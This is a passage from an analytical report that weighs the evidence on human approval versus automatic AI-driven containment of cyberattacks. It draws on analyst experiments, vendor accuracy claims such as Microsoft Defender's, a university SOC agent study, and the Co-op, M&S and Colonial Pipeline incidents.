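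The 77% gain in accuracy is a gain in the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious emails that get flagged). The score rose from 0.53 to 0.93, mainly because precision rose from 0.42 to 1.00. But that precision was guaranteed, because a perfect agent passes on only malicious emails and the analysts have no harmless ones to flag by mistake. With the less accurate agent, the F1 score still improved by 48%, but recall was 0.70 instead of 0.79. After an adjustment for the analysts' experience, the difference in recall was small enough to be due to chance.

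### Accepting the machine's mistakes

An analyst who approves whatever the machine proposes adds delay without adding protection. To test whether analysts did this, Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each set of emails, labelling a harmless email malicious and a malicious one harmless, each with a plausible explanation.

Analysts who saw the false "malicious" label accepted it 54% of the time. In the control group, 48% made the same mistake without seeing a label. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's malicious verdicts without checking them. The evidence is weak, because each analyst saw only one such email, and a true increase of 20 percentage points would also be consistent with these results. However, the analysts who saw the verdicts spent about 53% longer on malicious emails, which suggests they were examining them.

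The false "harmless" label had a much larger effect. Analysts who saw it missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Some of this deference was reasonable, because Bono had told them that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time. The labels also raised the share of harmless emails that analysts left alone from 65% to 86%. For every 20 emails labelled harmless, one of them wrongly, the labels prevented about four false alarms and caused about 0.3 additional missed attacks. At those rates, the labels did more good than harm unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm.

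Bono argues that analysts shouldn't look at the emails the agent dismisses, since they mostly agree with it. That would save much of their time. But even misled analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had dismissed, and if nobody looks, all of those emails get through. A company could compromise by having analysts check a random sample of dismissed emails with the agent's verdict hidden, which would also show how often the agent is wrong.

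For containment, the false "malicious" label matters more, because it resembles a proposal to isolate a healthy server. In the worked example of the renamed files, suppose a person approves 54% of such proposals after six minutes. If the attack does 5 units of damage a minute, the expected loss is 46.8, only slightly below the 48.5 for her own slow investigation. This is only an illustration, because emails and servers differ, but it shows how much the value of human approval depends on an error rate that few organisations have measured.

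Other experiments also suggest that advice changes what defenders do. Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues (2018) note in *Understanding Cyber Situational Awareness in a Cyber Security Game involving Recommendations* that, in earlier simulations, the presence and accuracy of a detection system's recommendations influenced both defenders and attackers. A company that installs an advisory tool may therefore face different attacks.

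It is hard to design advice that people will trust only when they should. Aref and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, but didn't help the person and the AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They also cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that displaying the AI's confidence helped people when the confidence was well calibrated and hurt them when it wasn't. Some of Canale's models gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, and an analyst considering a model's proposal to isolate a server would be better off not seeing that number.

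Speed can also be a misleading sign of good advice. In Aref and colleagues' game, players with forecasts finished in 378 seconds on average, compared with 460 for those without. The faster group may have used the forecasts to focus on the most likely targets, or followed them without thinking. Showing some players deliberately wrong forecasts would help distinguish these explanations, since only players who follow forecasts blindly should do much worse.

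### An agent compared with figures from working analysts

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that does more of an analyst's job. It receives an alert from a cloud system, searches the records for evidence and decides whether there has been an attack. The researchers work for Amazon Web Services and tested their own agent on cases they had built. They replayed patterns from 129 real incidents in test cloud accounts and used a language model to create variations, producing 794 cases. Of these, 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless activity that looked suspicious.

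The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the harmless alerts. Begimher and colleagues give figures of 85–90% and 70–80% for human analysts, which would mean the agent catches more attacks and raises about as many false alarms. However, the human figures come from the records of working SOCs, where analysts faced different alerts under time pressure and with incomplete information. If the test cases were easier than real alerts, the comparison favours the agent. The comparison could also be biased against the agent, because a working SOC can't count the attacks it never discovered, and the analysts' true detection rate may therefore be below 85%.

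The researchers could have made a direct comparison by giving a few dozen of the cases to analysts who hadn't seen them, with the same records and a realistic time limit. A human baseline needs several people because even specialists who aren't handling a live incident sometimes disagree. When two of the five security engineers who labelled the cases judged the same case, they disagreed on whether it was an attack about one time in 17 (94.2% agreement).

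The false-alarm figure is also uncertain. Begimher and colleagues report that the agent dismissed 73.4% of harmless alerts, but their results for four types of attack, weighted by the number of harmless cases in each, give about 69%. That would put the agent just below the human range. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Begimher and colleagues combine the two rates into one score that gives detection nine times the weight of dismissing false alarms. They reason that a missed attack leaves the intruder inside, while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. This weighting is sensible for an agent that reports to a person. But if the agent's verdict triggered isolation, a false alarm would interrupt somebody's service, and this agent would cause such an interruption for at least 27 of every 100 harmless alerts.

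The system did worst on alerts about malicious files, where it mistook 52% of the harmless cases for attacks. The researchers attribute this to the records it searched, which show what happens in a customer's cloud account but not what programs do inside a particular machine. The same information would be missing for an alert about renamed files on a server, so a better model wouldn't help much unless it could also read the server's own logs.

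The benchmark also measures whether an agent has investigated or only reworded the alert. For each attack, the engineers listed facts that a good investigation should uncover, such as which storage areas an intruder opened with a stolen key. Depending on the type of attack, the agent found between 18% and 42% of the facts that weren't already in the alert. It could therefore correctly report an attack without establishing how far the intruder had got. Containment depends on those details, because isolating the wrong machine leaves the attack running and causes an outage.

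### Plans for a NATO exercise

Teams make some of their most important decisions before any alert, when they choose what to defend and how many people to put on each task. In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen compared machine-made plans with those of human teams at Locked Shields 2025, a NATO exercise in which 17 teams defended a fictional country's military systems and infrastructure. All the teams received the same scenario and orders, so the researchers could give these to software too.

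They built five agents, ranging from one with a simple prompt to one with background documents and a tool for war-gaming its own plan. They ran each agent three times with each of three language models and kept the best of each three answers. Three people who had led national teams in the exercise then scored the 15 plans. The best agent's plan got 7 out of 10, and with one model the experts fully approved its choice of what to defend. Every other agent invented some of the assets or left some out. When an agent used the war-gaming tool to improve the best plan, the plan got worse. It focused on technical details, some of them invented, and no longer included the complete list of what the agent was supposed to defend.

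The agents were weakest on staffing. On average, their teams were 85% smaller than the human ones. The more successful human teams were also smaller than average, but only by 23%, so efficiency alone doesn't explain the size of the agents' teams. Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggest that the models may have learned from accounts of earlier exercises, which had far fewer participants.

The experts didn't score the human plans. The researchers reconstructed the teams' main decisions from reports written after the exercise, which describe each team's approach but not its full plan. We therefore can't say whether a typical team would have scored above or below the machine's 7 out of 10. The machine's score also depended on human help, because results varied a lot between runs and the researchers discarded the two weaker answers each time. A commander with enough time can also choose among several answers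 and catch errors, such as a team that is much too small, before anyone relies on the plan, but during an attack there may be time for only one answer. Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that agents can speed up planning but aren't ready to run a defence by themselves. They tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Whether a person and a machine do better together

Combining a person and a machine doesn't guarantee a better result, though people who favour human approval often assume the two will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies, describe the usual reasoning: software is fast and good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, while people understand context and adapt to unusual situations. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of many experiments on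 combinations of people and AI. As Aref and colleagues summarise it, the combinations on average failed to beat whichever of the two was better alone, mainly in tasks that, like containment, involved making decisions.

Bono's trial compares assisted analysts with unassisted ones, but it doesn't compare either group with the agent alone. We can estimate those comparisons from the published error rates. The table assumes 500 emails, 100 of them malicious, and 80% precision and recall for the agent.

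| Who decides | Malicious emails caught, out of 100 | Harmless emails flagged, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 82 | 143 |
| Agent alone | 80 | 20 |
| Analyst judges every email and sees the agent's verdict | 81 | 64 |
| Analyst checks only what the agent flags | 70 | 11 |

With the agent's help, the analyst raises less than half as many false alarms and misses about one more attack. The analyst helps the agent much less. An analyst who judges every email catches one more malicious email than the agent but flags 44 more harmless ones. If she checks only the emails the agent flags, she prevents about nine false alarms but lets through about ten malicious emails that the agent had caught. That check is worthwhile only if a false alarm does slightly more harm than a missed attack.

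These estimates depend on the agent's error rate, which Bono set by planting mistakes, based on Microsoft's internal measurements. A less accurate agent would leave the analyst more to correct. The estimates still show why human review can fail to improve on the agent's verdicts. The analysts had some ability to tell good verdicts from bad ones, rejecting 46% of the agent's false alarms and only 12% of its correct verdicts. But correct verdicts were four times as common as false alarms, so the mistaken rejections almost cancelled out the benefit of the justified ones. The more accurate a machine becomes, the better a person has to be at recognising its remaining mistakes for human review to improve the result.

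The analysts in the trial also saw much the same evidence as the agent. A person can add more if she knows something the machine can't find out. In the migration scenario, for example, a colleague who remembered the plan would have immediately rejected a proposal to isolate the server. By this reasoning, human approval is most useful where only staff know the organisation's plans, and becomes less useful as the machine gains access to tickets, calendars and change records. None of these experiments tested that directly.

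Comparing human teams with and without a defensive agent under realistic conditions would take many teams. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, by Blakely, Billings and colleagues, describes a 2022 exercise in which six teams competed. Their tasks included monitoring a simulated local power grid that supported each team's network. The organisers gave a prototype defensive agent to three teams, chosen at random. Random assignment makes this design fairer than most, but six teams are very few. Even if all three teams with the agent had beaten all three without it, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of that result if the agent made no difference. A single exercise is also too short to show how a team changes as it gets used to its software. Wang and colleagues found that few studies of any kind examine how people and agents improve together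 over a long period.

The experiments provide the least evidence on time pressure, which is the main argument for letting a machine act alone. The players in Aref and colleagues' game could take as long as they liked. Bono paid analysts partly for speed but gave them all the same incentive, so the trial doesn't measure how many more mistakes they would make in half the time. Prebot and colleagues did vary the attacker's speed, along with its knowledge of the network. A more useful experiment would give analysts the same alerts and machine proposals but different deadlines, and count missed attacks and wrongful containments at each deadline.

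The worked example shows how a security team could use the results. If an attack does 5 units of damage a minute, each extra minute a person spends checking a proposal adds 1.5 units to the expected loss. Each percentage point she cuts from her rate of wrongful approvals lowers that loss by 0.7 units. She should keep checking as long as another minute cuts the rate by more than about two percentage points. If the attack does 10 units of damage a minute, another minute must cut the rate by more than four points.

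## Records from automatic containment and AI tools in daily use

On many real networks, software already contains attacks without prior human approval. One example is automatic attack disruption, the feature that interfered with Prinos and Brush's trials. Microsoft introduced it in November 2022 as part of its Defender security products. Microsoft has published impressive figures for the feature's speed and accuracy, but we can use them to compare it with a human responder only if we know what they measure.

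### How automatic attack disruption works

Defender first groups related alerts into one incident. A strange login, a suspicious email and an unusual program on a laptop may each be harmless, but they are more alarming if they all involve the same person's account. Microsoft explained some of the methods in 2022, when the system reacted only to ransomware that had started encrypting files. It looked for sudden rises in alerts across an organisation, suspicious activity on computers that had connected to one another, and related steps an attacker had spread out over time on one computer. In one attack, it intervened after attackers had encrypted files on 3.9% of the organisation's devices.

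Defender next identifies and contains the accounts and devices that the attacker controls. Microsoft's current documentation lists several methods. The mildest leaves an account active but stops it from reaching the devices that Defender protects. A stronger one disables the account in the company's directory. Defender can also isolate a computer so that it communicates with little except security services. AvivSharon (2025) explains in the Microsoft blog post *Automatic attack disruption* that fully isolating a critical server could disrupt the business, so Defender blocks only the functions that the attacker is using. CyberExperts (2026) noted in August that automatic isolation applies only to workstations and ends after a limited time.

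Staff can see each action Defender takes and reverse it afterwards. They can also exempt particular accounts and devices in advance, but Microsoft advises against this because an exempt account is open to an attacker. The documentation describes this arrangement as full control, although Defender does not need anyone's approval before it acts.

### Containment in 128 seconds

Microsoft gives a detailed timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. A user opened a malicious file, which used a genuine Windows program to download more malware. Two detectors triggered alerts at 09:23:20. Microsoft Defender took 102 seconds to combine the alerts and select a response, which was to isolate the computer, at 09:25:02. The isolation took another 26 seconds and was complete at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first detection.

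The attack may have begun much earlier. The timeline lists the file as opened between 08:30 and 09:22, but a list of techniques further down the page gives the time as about 09:23. Containment could therefore have taken from about 2 to 55 minutes, counted from the start of the attack.

Microsoft saw no further malicious activity after isolating the device, so the isolation probably worked. It says that waiting for a person might have given the attacker time to steal passwords, but it doesn't estimate how long QNET's analysts would have taken. In some organisations, nobody would have investigated the alert. Microsoft cites a 2026 report it produced with the research firm Omdia, in which 42% of alerts went uninvestigated because teams lacked the capacity. That figure covers all alerts, and analysts presumably skip fewer of the severe ones.

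In June 2025, Microsoft claimed that Defender stops ransomware attacks in three minutes on average. It doesn't say when timing starts or how many attacks the average covers. If timing starts at detection, as in the QNET case, the average leaves out the time the intruder had already spent inside. Missed attacks can't lengthen the average, as with the machine's median in Canale's simulation. Microsoft's page also warrants some caution because it reports a 300% fall in customers' likelihood of having their files encrypted, and a likelihood can't fall by more than 100%.

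That page also describes an attack on a company that used Microsoft's security software on its user devices and a competitor's on its servers. The attackers tried to encrypt about 2,100 devices and 1,000 servers. In the second of two waves, they encrypted fewer than 1% of the devices but every server that used the other product. The case isn't a clean natural experiment, because servers and user devices are different targets and Microsoft chose which case to publish. It also compares two security products, so it doesn't show what an analyst would have achieved.

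Microsoft said in 2023 that attack disruption had saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption, citing only "Microsoft internal data". Counting a device as saved requires assuming that the attackers would otherwise have encrypted it, and deciding when the attack is over. In one case Microsoft describes, Defender contained a stolen account and protected the devices, but the attackers returned later that day with other accounts, which Defender also blocked. If it had failed, devices it had protected earlier might still have been encrypted that day.

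### What 99% and 99.99% count

On a June 2025 page, Microsoft says that Defender acts only when it is more than 99.99% confident that an attack is under way. Microsoft gives the threshold as "99% or higher" in its current documentation and as 99% in its announcement of automatic isolation. It says that it disrupts 35,000 incidents a month. If these percentages were the share of disruptions that were justified, three or four disruptions a month would be wrongful at 99.99% and 350 at 99%.

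The two figures may measure different things. The documentation defines confidence as a detector's precision, whereas the 99.99% could be the probability that the software assigns to an attack before it acts. If so, the figure would be a setting, and it might not match the actual results because such probabilities can be poorly calibrated. Microsoft doesn't explain which measure it used.

The 99% is at least based on results, but the documentation doesn't give the number of cases. Microsoft classifies each alarm as true or false by combining the outputs of its machine-learning models, links between alerts from different products, and its experts' judgement. If the models that help to trigger containment also help to grade it, they may repeat the same mistake. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024), a paper about a Microsoft system that supplies evidence for these decisions,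 also reports 99% precision, based on customer feedback and investigations by Microsoft's researchers. It is unclear how Microsoft counts customers who never respond. If a customer reverses a mistake without reporting it, the software could look more accurate than it is.

Precision also doesn't measure whether Defender contained the right account, or how much disruption the containment caused.

### How many actions a claim needs

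Suppose that reviewers check *n* independent containments and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, there must be no more than a 5% chance of a perfect record when *p* is 0.0001:

*0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956*

Showing that the error rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 containments without a mistake, or about 47,000 with one mistake. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 without a mistake. A company whose software contained one account a week could check the 99% claim in about six years, but it would need 576 years to check the 99.99% claim. Only a supplier, or someone with access to many customers' records, can test the higher figure.

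Microsoft probably has enough cases to test whether its error rate is below 0.01%. It says it disabled or contained 120,000 compromised accounts in six months. If independent reviewers checked all of them, they could find up to six mistakes and still put the rate below that threshold. But Microsoft hasn't published an error count, and by calling all 120,000 accounts "compromised" it assumes it made no errors.

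The calculation also treats each containment as an independent test. One bad detector could disable hundreds of accounts in an afternoon, so it would be safer to count incidents than accounts. Reviewers also miss mistakes, and if they noticed only half of them, the calculation would require about 60,000 containments with no visible mistake. Microsoft also keeps changing its detectors, so an excellent record for last year's version is only indirect evidence about this year's.

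### Attacks that the software leaves alone

A responder could reach 99% precision by acting only in the most obvious cases and ignoring every other attack. Microsoft doesn't give recall alongside its precision figures for attack disruption, so we can't tell from those figures what share of attacks the system misses.

In the Microsoft blog post *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, DorFenigshtein (2025) describes an improved method for protecting important servers and says that 40% of the incidents it acted on were attacks that Defender would previously have missed. If that is right, the earlier version caught at most 60% of the attacks that the new one catches. It probably caught a smaller share of all attacks, because the figure leaves out those that both versions missed.

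*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) reports error counts for a different Microsoft tool, which suggests verdicts and containment actions to analysts. Freitas and Gharib tested the tool against the verdicts of customers' own analysts. The counts below come from one region.

| Analysts' verdict | Tool: attack | Tool: harmless or false alarm |
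|---|---|---|
| Attack | 929 | 220 |
| Harmless or false alarm | 128 | 7,883 |

The tool labelled 220 of the 1,149 attacks (19%) as harmless, and 12% of the incidents it labelled as attacks were not attacks. Freitas and Gharib call the first mistake "rare (2.4%)", but their percentage is a share of all 9,160 incidents. Analysts in different SOCs also disagree about what counts as harmless, so some of the tool's apparent mistakes may be differences of definition.

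The tool shows a verdict only when the verdict is expected to be right at least 90% of the time, which limits it to 41% of incidents. Freitas and Gharib say that fully automatic responses would need a threshold of about 99%, and that this often makes full automation impractical. Attack disruption shows that full automation is practical for some attacks. But a stricter threshold generally leaves more attacks for people to deal with, so the automated system's overall safety also depends on how quickly and accurately they handle those attacks.

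The tool did much better at choosing a response, with an average score of 0.99 out of 1. However, Freitas and Gharib tested this only on alerts where analysts had contained an account, isolated a device or stopped a virtual machine. In the dataset they released, about 26,000 of 1.6 million alerts had a recorded response. The high score therefore shows that the tool can predict which kind of containment an analyst will choose, but the test didn't measure whether it can identify when a server should be left alone.

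### CrowdStrike's 98%

CrowdStrike is clearer about its method. In the data sheet for Charlotte AI, its assistant for security teams, it claims over 98% accuracy in sorting real threats from false alarms. It defines accuracy as the share of decisions that match those of its own expert team, and says it built the tool on years of that team's decisions. If those experts tend to overlook a certain kind of attack, the tool may learn to overlook it too, and those misses would still count as accurate.

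Overall accuracy also depends heavily on what share of alerts are real attacks. If 20 out of every 1,000 alerts were attacks, software that dismissed every alert would be right 98% of the time. CrowdStrike doesn't publish that share, or separate rates for missed attacks and false alarms. CrowdStrike's figure also can't be compared with Microsoft's 99%, because it measures how the tool sorts alerts. The company says security teams decide whether to escalate them.

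### Containment that disrupts legitimate work

If Microsoft's precision were exactly 99%, its customers would experience hundreds of wrongful disruptions a month. There are too few detailed public reports to show whether this happens. Companies have little reason to publicise such mistakes, and an employee who loses access for ten minutes may never learn why. The lack of well-documented cases could therefore mean that mistakes are rare, that they do little harm, or that nobody reports them.

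In the best-described incident, a correct containment still caused trouble. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for SANS, recounts an attack from the spring of 2025. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), a user had typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts mistook these changes for signs of an intruder spreading through the network, and called in the organisation's security leadership before they discovered that Defender was responsible.

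The machine's first containment was correct and fast, but it created new evidence that looked like an attack, and people spent time responding to it. This kind of harm is easy to overlook because the incident would count as a success in a log that recorded only whether the first containment was justified.

Enriquez also tested whether an attacker could use the feature to harm the organisation it protects. In a laboratory network with 18 user accounts, simulated attacks on several accounts led Defender to disable all 18, including the administrator's. Each containment may have been reasonable by itself, but together they left nobody able to use the domain. The result also weakens the assurance that staff can reverse any action, since they need a working account to do so. However, this was one test of a small network, and real organisations may have exemptions or spare administrator accounts.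 Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that customers can exclude particular users and devices and should otherwise leave the feature on because even a few more minutes of an attack can be costly.

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. The software wasn't responding to an attack, so the outage isn't evidence of how often automatic responders misjudge one. But it shows that a single fault in a widely used security product can disable many organisations at once, whereas an analyst's mistake usually affects only one.

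### Faster work in live SOCs

Studies of AI assistants in working security operations centres provide more evidence about how people use these tools, though these assistants advise people and don't contain attacks by themselves. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, examined 95,522 incidents at organisations that used Microsoft's products. They matched 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for analysts, with 88 similar ones that hadn't, and compared how the time needed to resolve an incident changed in each group.

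There was no clear difference in the first two months, but by the third month the adopters' resolution time had fallen by 30% relative to the other group. This estimate is very uncertain. Given the reported standard error, the improvement could be anywhere from almost zero to about 50%, and the result is no longer statistically significant when the researchers include very short incidents.

All three researchers work for Microsoft, but they acknowledge that the study's main weakness is that organisations chose whether to adopt Copilot. An organisation with a newly increased security budget might have bought the tool and hired more analysts at the same time. Organisations that expected the greatest benefit were also the most likely to buy it. The matching accounts for size, industry and country, but not for these differences.

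Even if Copilot caused the whole improvement, the study wouldn't show that it made responses safer. The study measures the time from when an analyst opens an incident to when someone marks it as resolved, which excludes the time an alert spends in the queue. An analyst who wrongly closes a real attack after two minutes improves the average. The main analysis also leaves out incidents that took more than 12 hours, which probably include some of the most serious intrusions.

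### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed study of a single team. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for 14 months and built an agent to help with routine work. Given an alert, the agent searches the records an analyst would search and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can't change anything on the network. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026.

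The analysts used at least part of the agent's text in 98 of their 108 reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 72. They deleted its recommended action in 34 reports, at least twice because someone had already carried it out, and never recommended a stronger action than the agent had. If the agent had been able to act on its own recommendations, it might have acted about 30 times when the analyst saw no need to, though not all of those actions would have been containment. People can therefore find a machine's research useful without trusting its decisions.

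Many of the disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the agent lacked. The agent was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same service, which lets people connect to a computer from outside the network. Such connections would look suspicious at many companies, but students at this university often set them up. The analysts knew this, but the agent could not have found it out with its tools. The migration scenario involves the same kind of gap. Such a gap may be temporary, because someone who notices the pattern can add it to the agent's instructions, which analysts in the study could edit.

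The way the agent presented its evidence may also have affected how often analysts used it. In the first month, they used it for only three of the 108 alerts. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, so that analysts could check a fact at a glance, and use began to grow. By the last four weeks of the trial, it was handling nearly half of the SOC's alerts. The agent's instructions and other things also changed over this period, so the screenshots may not explain all of the growth.

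Screenshots can prove that the agent looked something up, but not that it drew the right conclusion. The agent made one clear error among the seven outright disagreements. An alert mentioned a piece of malware as background information, and the agent looked up the malware and reported it as though it were on the computer in question. In another case, the agent invented a suspicious web address, which the analyst discovered only by asking where the address had come from. The study can't show how many such inventions the analysts missed.

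For the same reason, the study can't establish whether the agent or the analysts were more accurate. The analysts saw the agent's draft before they decided, and they chose which alerts to give it. No independent expert re-examined the alerts, so when the agent and the analysts agreed, both could have been wrong. The agent also ran mainly on a fairly small model that the university could host itself, and a larger one might perform differently.

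The researchers estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. With its help, those users took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per alert, but the times without it come from their own recollection. Towards the end, one of them said of the agent, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Nobody tested how well that analyst could still work without it.

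## Decisions made by people during real attacks

Few organisations publicly explain why their staff contained an attack when they did. Those that do are usually defending themselves, but they describe human decisions in more detail than the experiments can. They are also an unrepresentative sample. In July 2025 Archie Norman, chairman of Marks and Spencer (M&S), told members of parliament that he had reason to believe two large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025).

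### Co-op's week-long containment

On Friday 25 April 2025, someone impersonated an employee of Co-op, a British retailer owned by its members, and got the employee's account reset after answering several security questions. About an hour later, the intruders began to misuse the account. Rob Elsey, Co-op's chief digital information officer, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that Co-op's software immediately restricted what the account could do and alerted the security team, who logged in within minutes (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

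The first containment was therefore automatic. For the next 12 to 24 hours, the team locked accounts in what Elsey called "a bit of a firefight". By Sunday they had also restricted remote access, which stopped some staff from working at home. By then they knew the attack was real, but forensic specialists had only just started to work out how far it had gone.

On Thursday 1 May, software inside the network tried to contact a website that the attackers controlled. Intruders often use such a connection to download ransomware. Co-op's defences recognised the address as hostile and blocked the traffic. But Elsey said he was watching about 4,000 website contacts a minute, and that one of them might be to a hostile site that wasn't on any list. The team therefore stopped all communication in that part of the network. Dominic Kendal-Ward, Co-op's company secretary, dated the shutdown to Friday 2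 May, when the company also established that the intruders had copied members' data.

The team then found that the intruders had reached several of the network's main controllers. The team kept the block in place for about a week while it rebuilt some 40 key systems, and restored services after about two weeks. Co-op contained the first account within minutes but took at least a week to contain the intrusion, so timing only the first action would make containment look much faster than it was.

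Shops stayed open and online sales continued, because they ran on separate parts of the network. But warehouses went back to paper, which slowed deliveries. The legal services business stopped taking new clients because its staff logged in through the systems that Elsey's team had locked down. The intruders kept copies of members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth.

Kendal-Ward told the committee that Co-op's actions had prevented the attackers from deploying ransomware. The attackers have said the same about the shutdown, but both sides have an interest in the claim, since the attackers benefit from seeming dangerous and Co-op benefits from showing that the disruption was worthwhile. The attempted connection and the compromised controllers make a ransomware attack plausible, but Co-op's defences had already detected and blocked that connection. The shutdown prevented ransomware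 only if the attackers had another way to deliver it, and Elsey didn't say that his team found one.

An autonomous responder could have shut down that part of the network on Thursday, as soon as the software tried to contact the attackers. This might have saved about a day. The responder would have needed permission to keep that part offline indefinitely, and information on which services depended on it, including warehouse orders and the lawyers' logins. A machine can check 4,000 contacts a minute against a list, far more than a person can, but it would have had the same problem as the team with an address that nobody had yet identified as hostile.

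Shutting down on 25 April might have saved more, but the evidence then was much weaker. The team had seen one account behave maliciously, and Kendal-Ward said that Co-op faces cyberattacks every week. If software responded to each one with a shutdown that took two weeks to reverse, the warehouses would have to use paper permanently. We also can't tell whether an earlier shutdown would have protected the members' data, because neither witness said when the intruders copied it.

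### Why Marks and Spencer is not a control group

M&S was attacked eight days before Co-op. Norman told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the intruders got in on 17 April, the Thursday before Easter, also by impersonating someone. The company noticed them late on Saturday afternoon, and its crisis team met at 10 that evening. It then took many of its systems down to protect them. The intruders first contacted M&S about a week after they got in. Norman said that by the time attackers make themselves known, a company will have to rebuild its systems whatever it does.

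M&S stopped selling online for nearly seven weeks and estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by £300 million. TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025) reports that M&S expected to recover up to half of this through insurance, savings and other measures. Norman put the loss from online sales at roughly £10 million a week, or less than £70 million of the total. He didn't divide the rest between damage by the attackers and disruption from the company's own shutdown, so we can't work out from the £300 million estimate how much the decision to shut down cost.

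| | Co-op | M&S |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders got in | 25 April | 17 April |
| Company noticed them | Within minutes of the first misuse | 19 April |
| Network | Divided into separate zones | Older systems with many connections between them |
| Services most affected | Ordering, warehouses and legal services | Online shopping |
| Time to restore those services | About two weeks | Nearly seven weeks |

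Co-op may have recovered faster than M&S for reasons other than its greater willingness to shut systems down. Norman said that Co-op had probably acted more radically, but Co-op also detected its intruders sooner, and its divided network made it harder for them to spread and easier for staff to close one section without closing the shops. The attack on M&S began just before a holiday weekend, and M&S had more to lose online, where it makes a third of its clothing and home sales. Both companies shut systems down, so comparing them doesn't show what happens to a company that leaves everything running.

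Co-op may also have learned something from the attack on M&S. Its executives had seen news reports that M&S was in trouble, though they didn't discuss the details with M&S until later. Any of these differences could explain Co-op's faster recovery. The two cases also don't compare people with machines, since people ordered both shutdowns and only Co-op's executives described an automatic first response.

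### Colonial Pipeline's shutdown

The Colonial Pipeline Company carries fuel through 5,500 miles of pipeline from refineries on the US Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, and supplies about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021) gives the chief executive's timeline of the attack. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of the office systems and told the supervisor of the control centre, who ordered the whole pipeline to be shut down. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and confirmed it was complete at 6:10.

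Colonial knew from the note that criminals had encrypted some of its systems and claimed to have copied its data. Nobody there knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and they wouldn't know for days whether the attackers had reached the separate network that controls the pipeline. They also couldn't rule out a physical attack, so employees later drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline.

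A month later, Blount defended the order at a Senate hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). He said that even a 1% chance that the attackers had compromised the control network was enough to justify shutting the pipeline down. In terms of expected loss, that is true only if a necessary shutdown prevents at least 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary one causes. The ratio could be that high, because an attacker who could change the pressure in a fuel pipeline might cause a spill or an explosion. But Blount didn't estimate either harm. The harm from an unnecessary shutdown also depends on how long it lasts, and at 5 a.m. the supervisor could hardly have known that the pipeline would be out of service until the following Wednesday evening.

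By then, nearly 16,000 filling stations had run out of fuel, according to one senator at the hearing. Blount described people filling garbage bags with gasoline and fighting in queues at the pumps. The supervisor's order may not have caused all of this. Colonial had to repair several office systems before it could restart the pipeline safely. If the pipeline couldn't have run for long without those systems, the order only made it stop sooner.

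At the time of the hearing, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had entered the control network. Blount added that DarkSide, the group responsible, doesn't usually attack such networks. The supervisor knew neither fact when ordering the shutdown, so calling the order a mistake because of them would be outcome bias. The finding also doesn't show whether the shutdown stopped the attack from spreading, because the attackers may never have tried to reach the control network.

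Blount also decided to negotiate with the attackers before he knew how much of the company's network they had damaged. He made that decision on the evening of 7 May, and Colonial paid them $4.4 million the next day, still without knowing the extent of the damage. Its backups turned out to be good, but investigators needed days to check them, and the decryption tool that Colonial bought worked imperfectly. If Blount had waited for the results, he might have saved the company the money, but he might also have added days to the fuel shortage if the backups had been bad.

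### What a machine could have done at Colonial

Everyone at Colonial had the authority to stop work if they believed its systems were unsafe, and Blount said that his employees did what they were trained to do. So the supervisor was applying something close to a fixed rule. Software with the same rule and authority could have begun the shutdown nearly an hour earlier. But it would have had no more information than the supervisor, and the pipeline would still have been out of service for more than five days. The earlier shutdown would have helped only if the attackers had reached the control network in that time.

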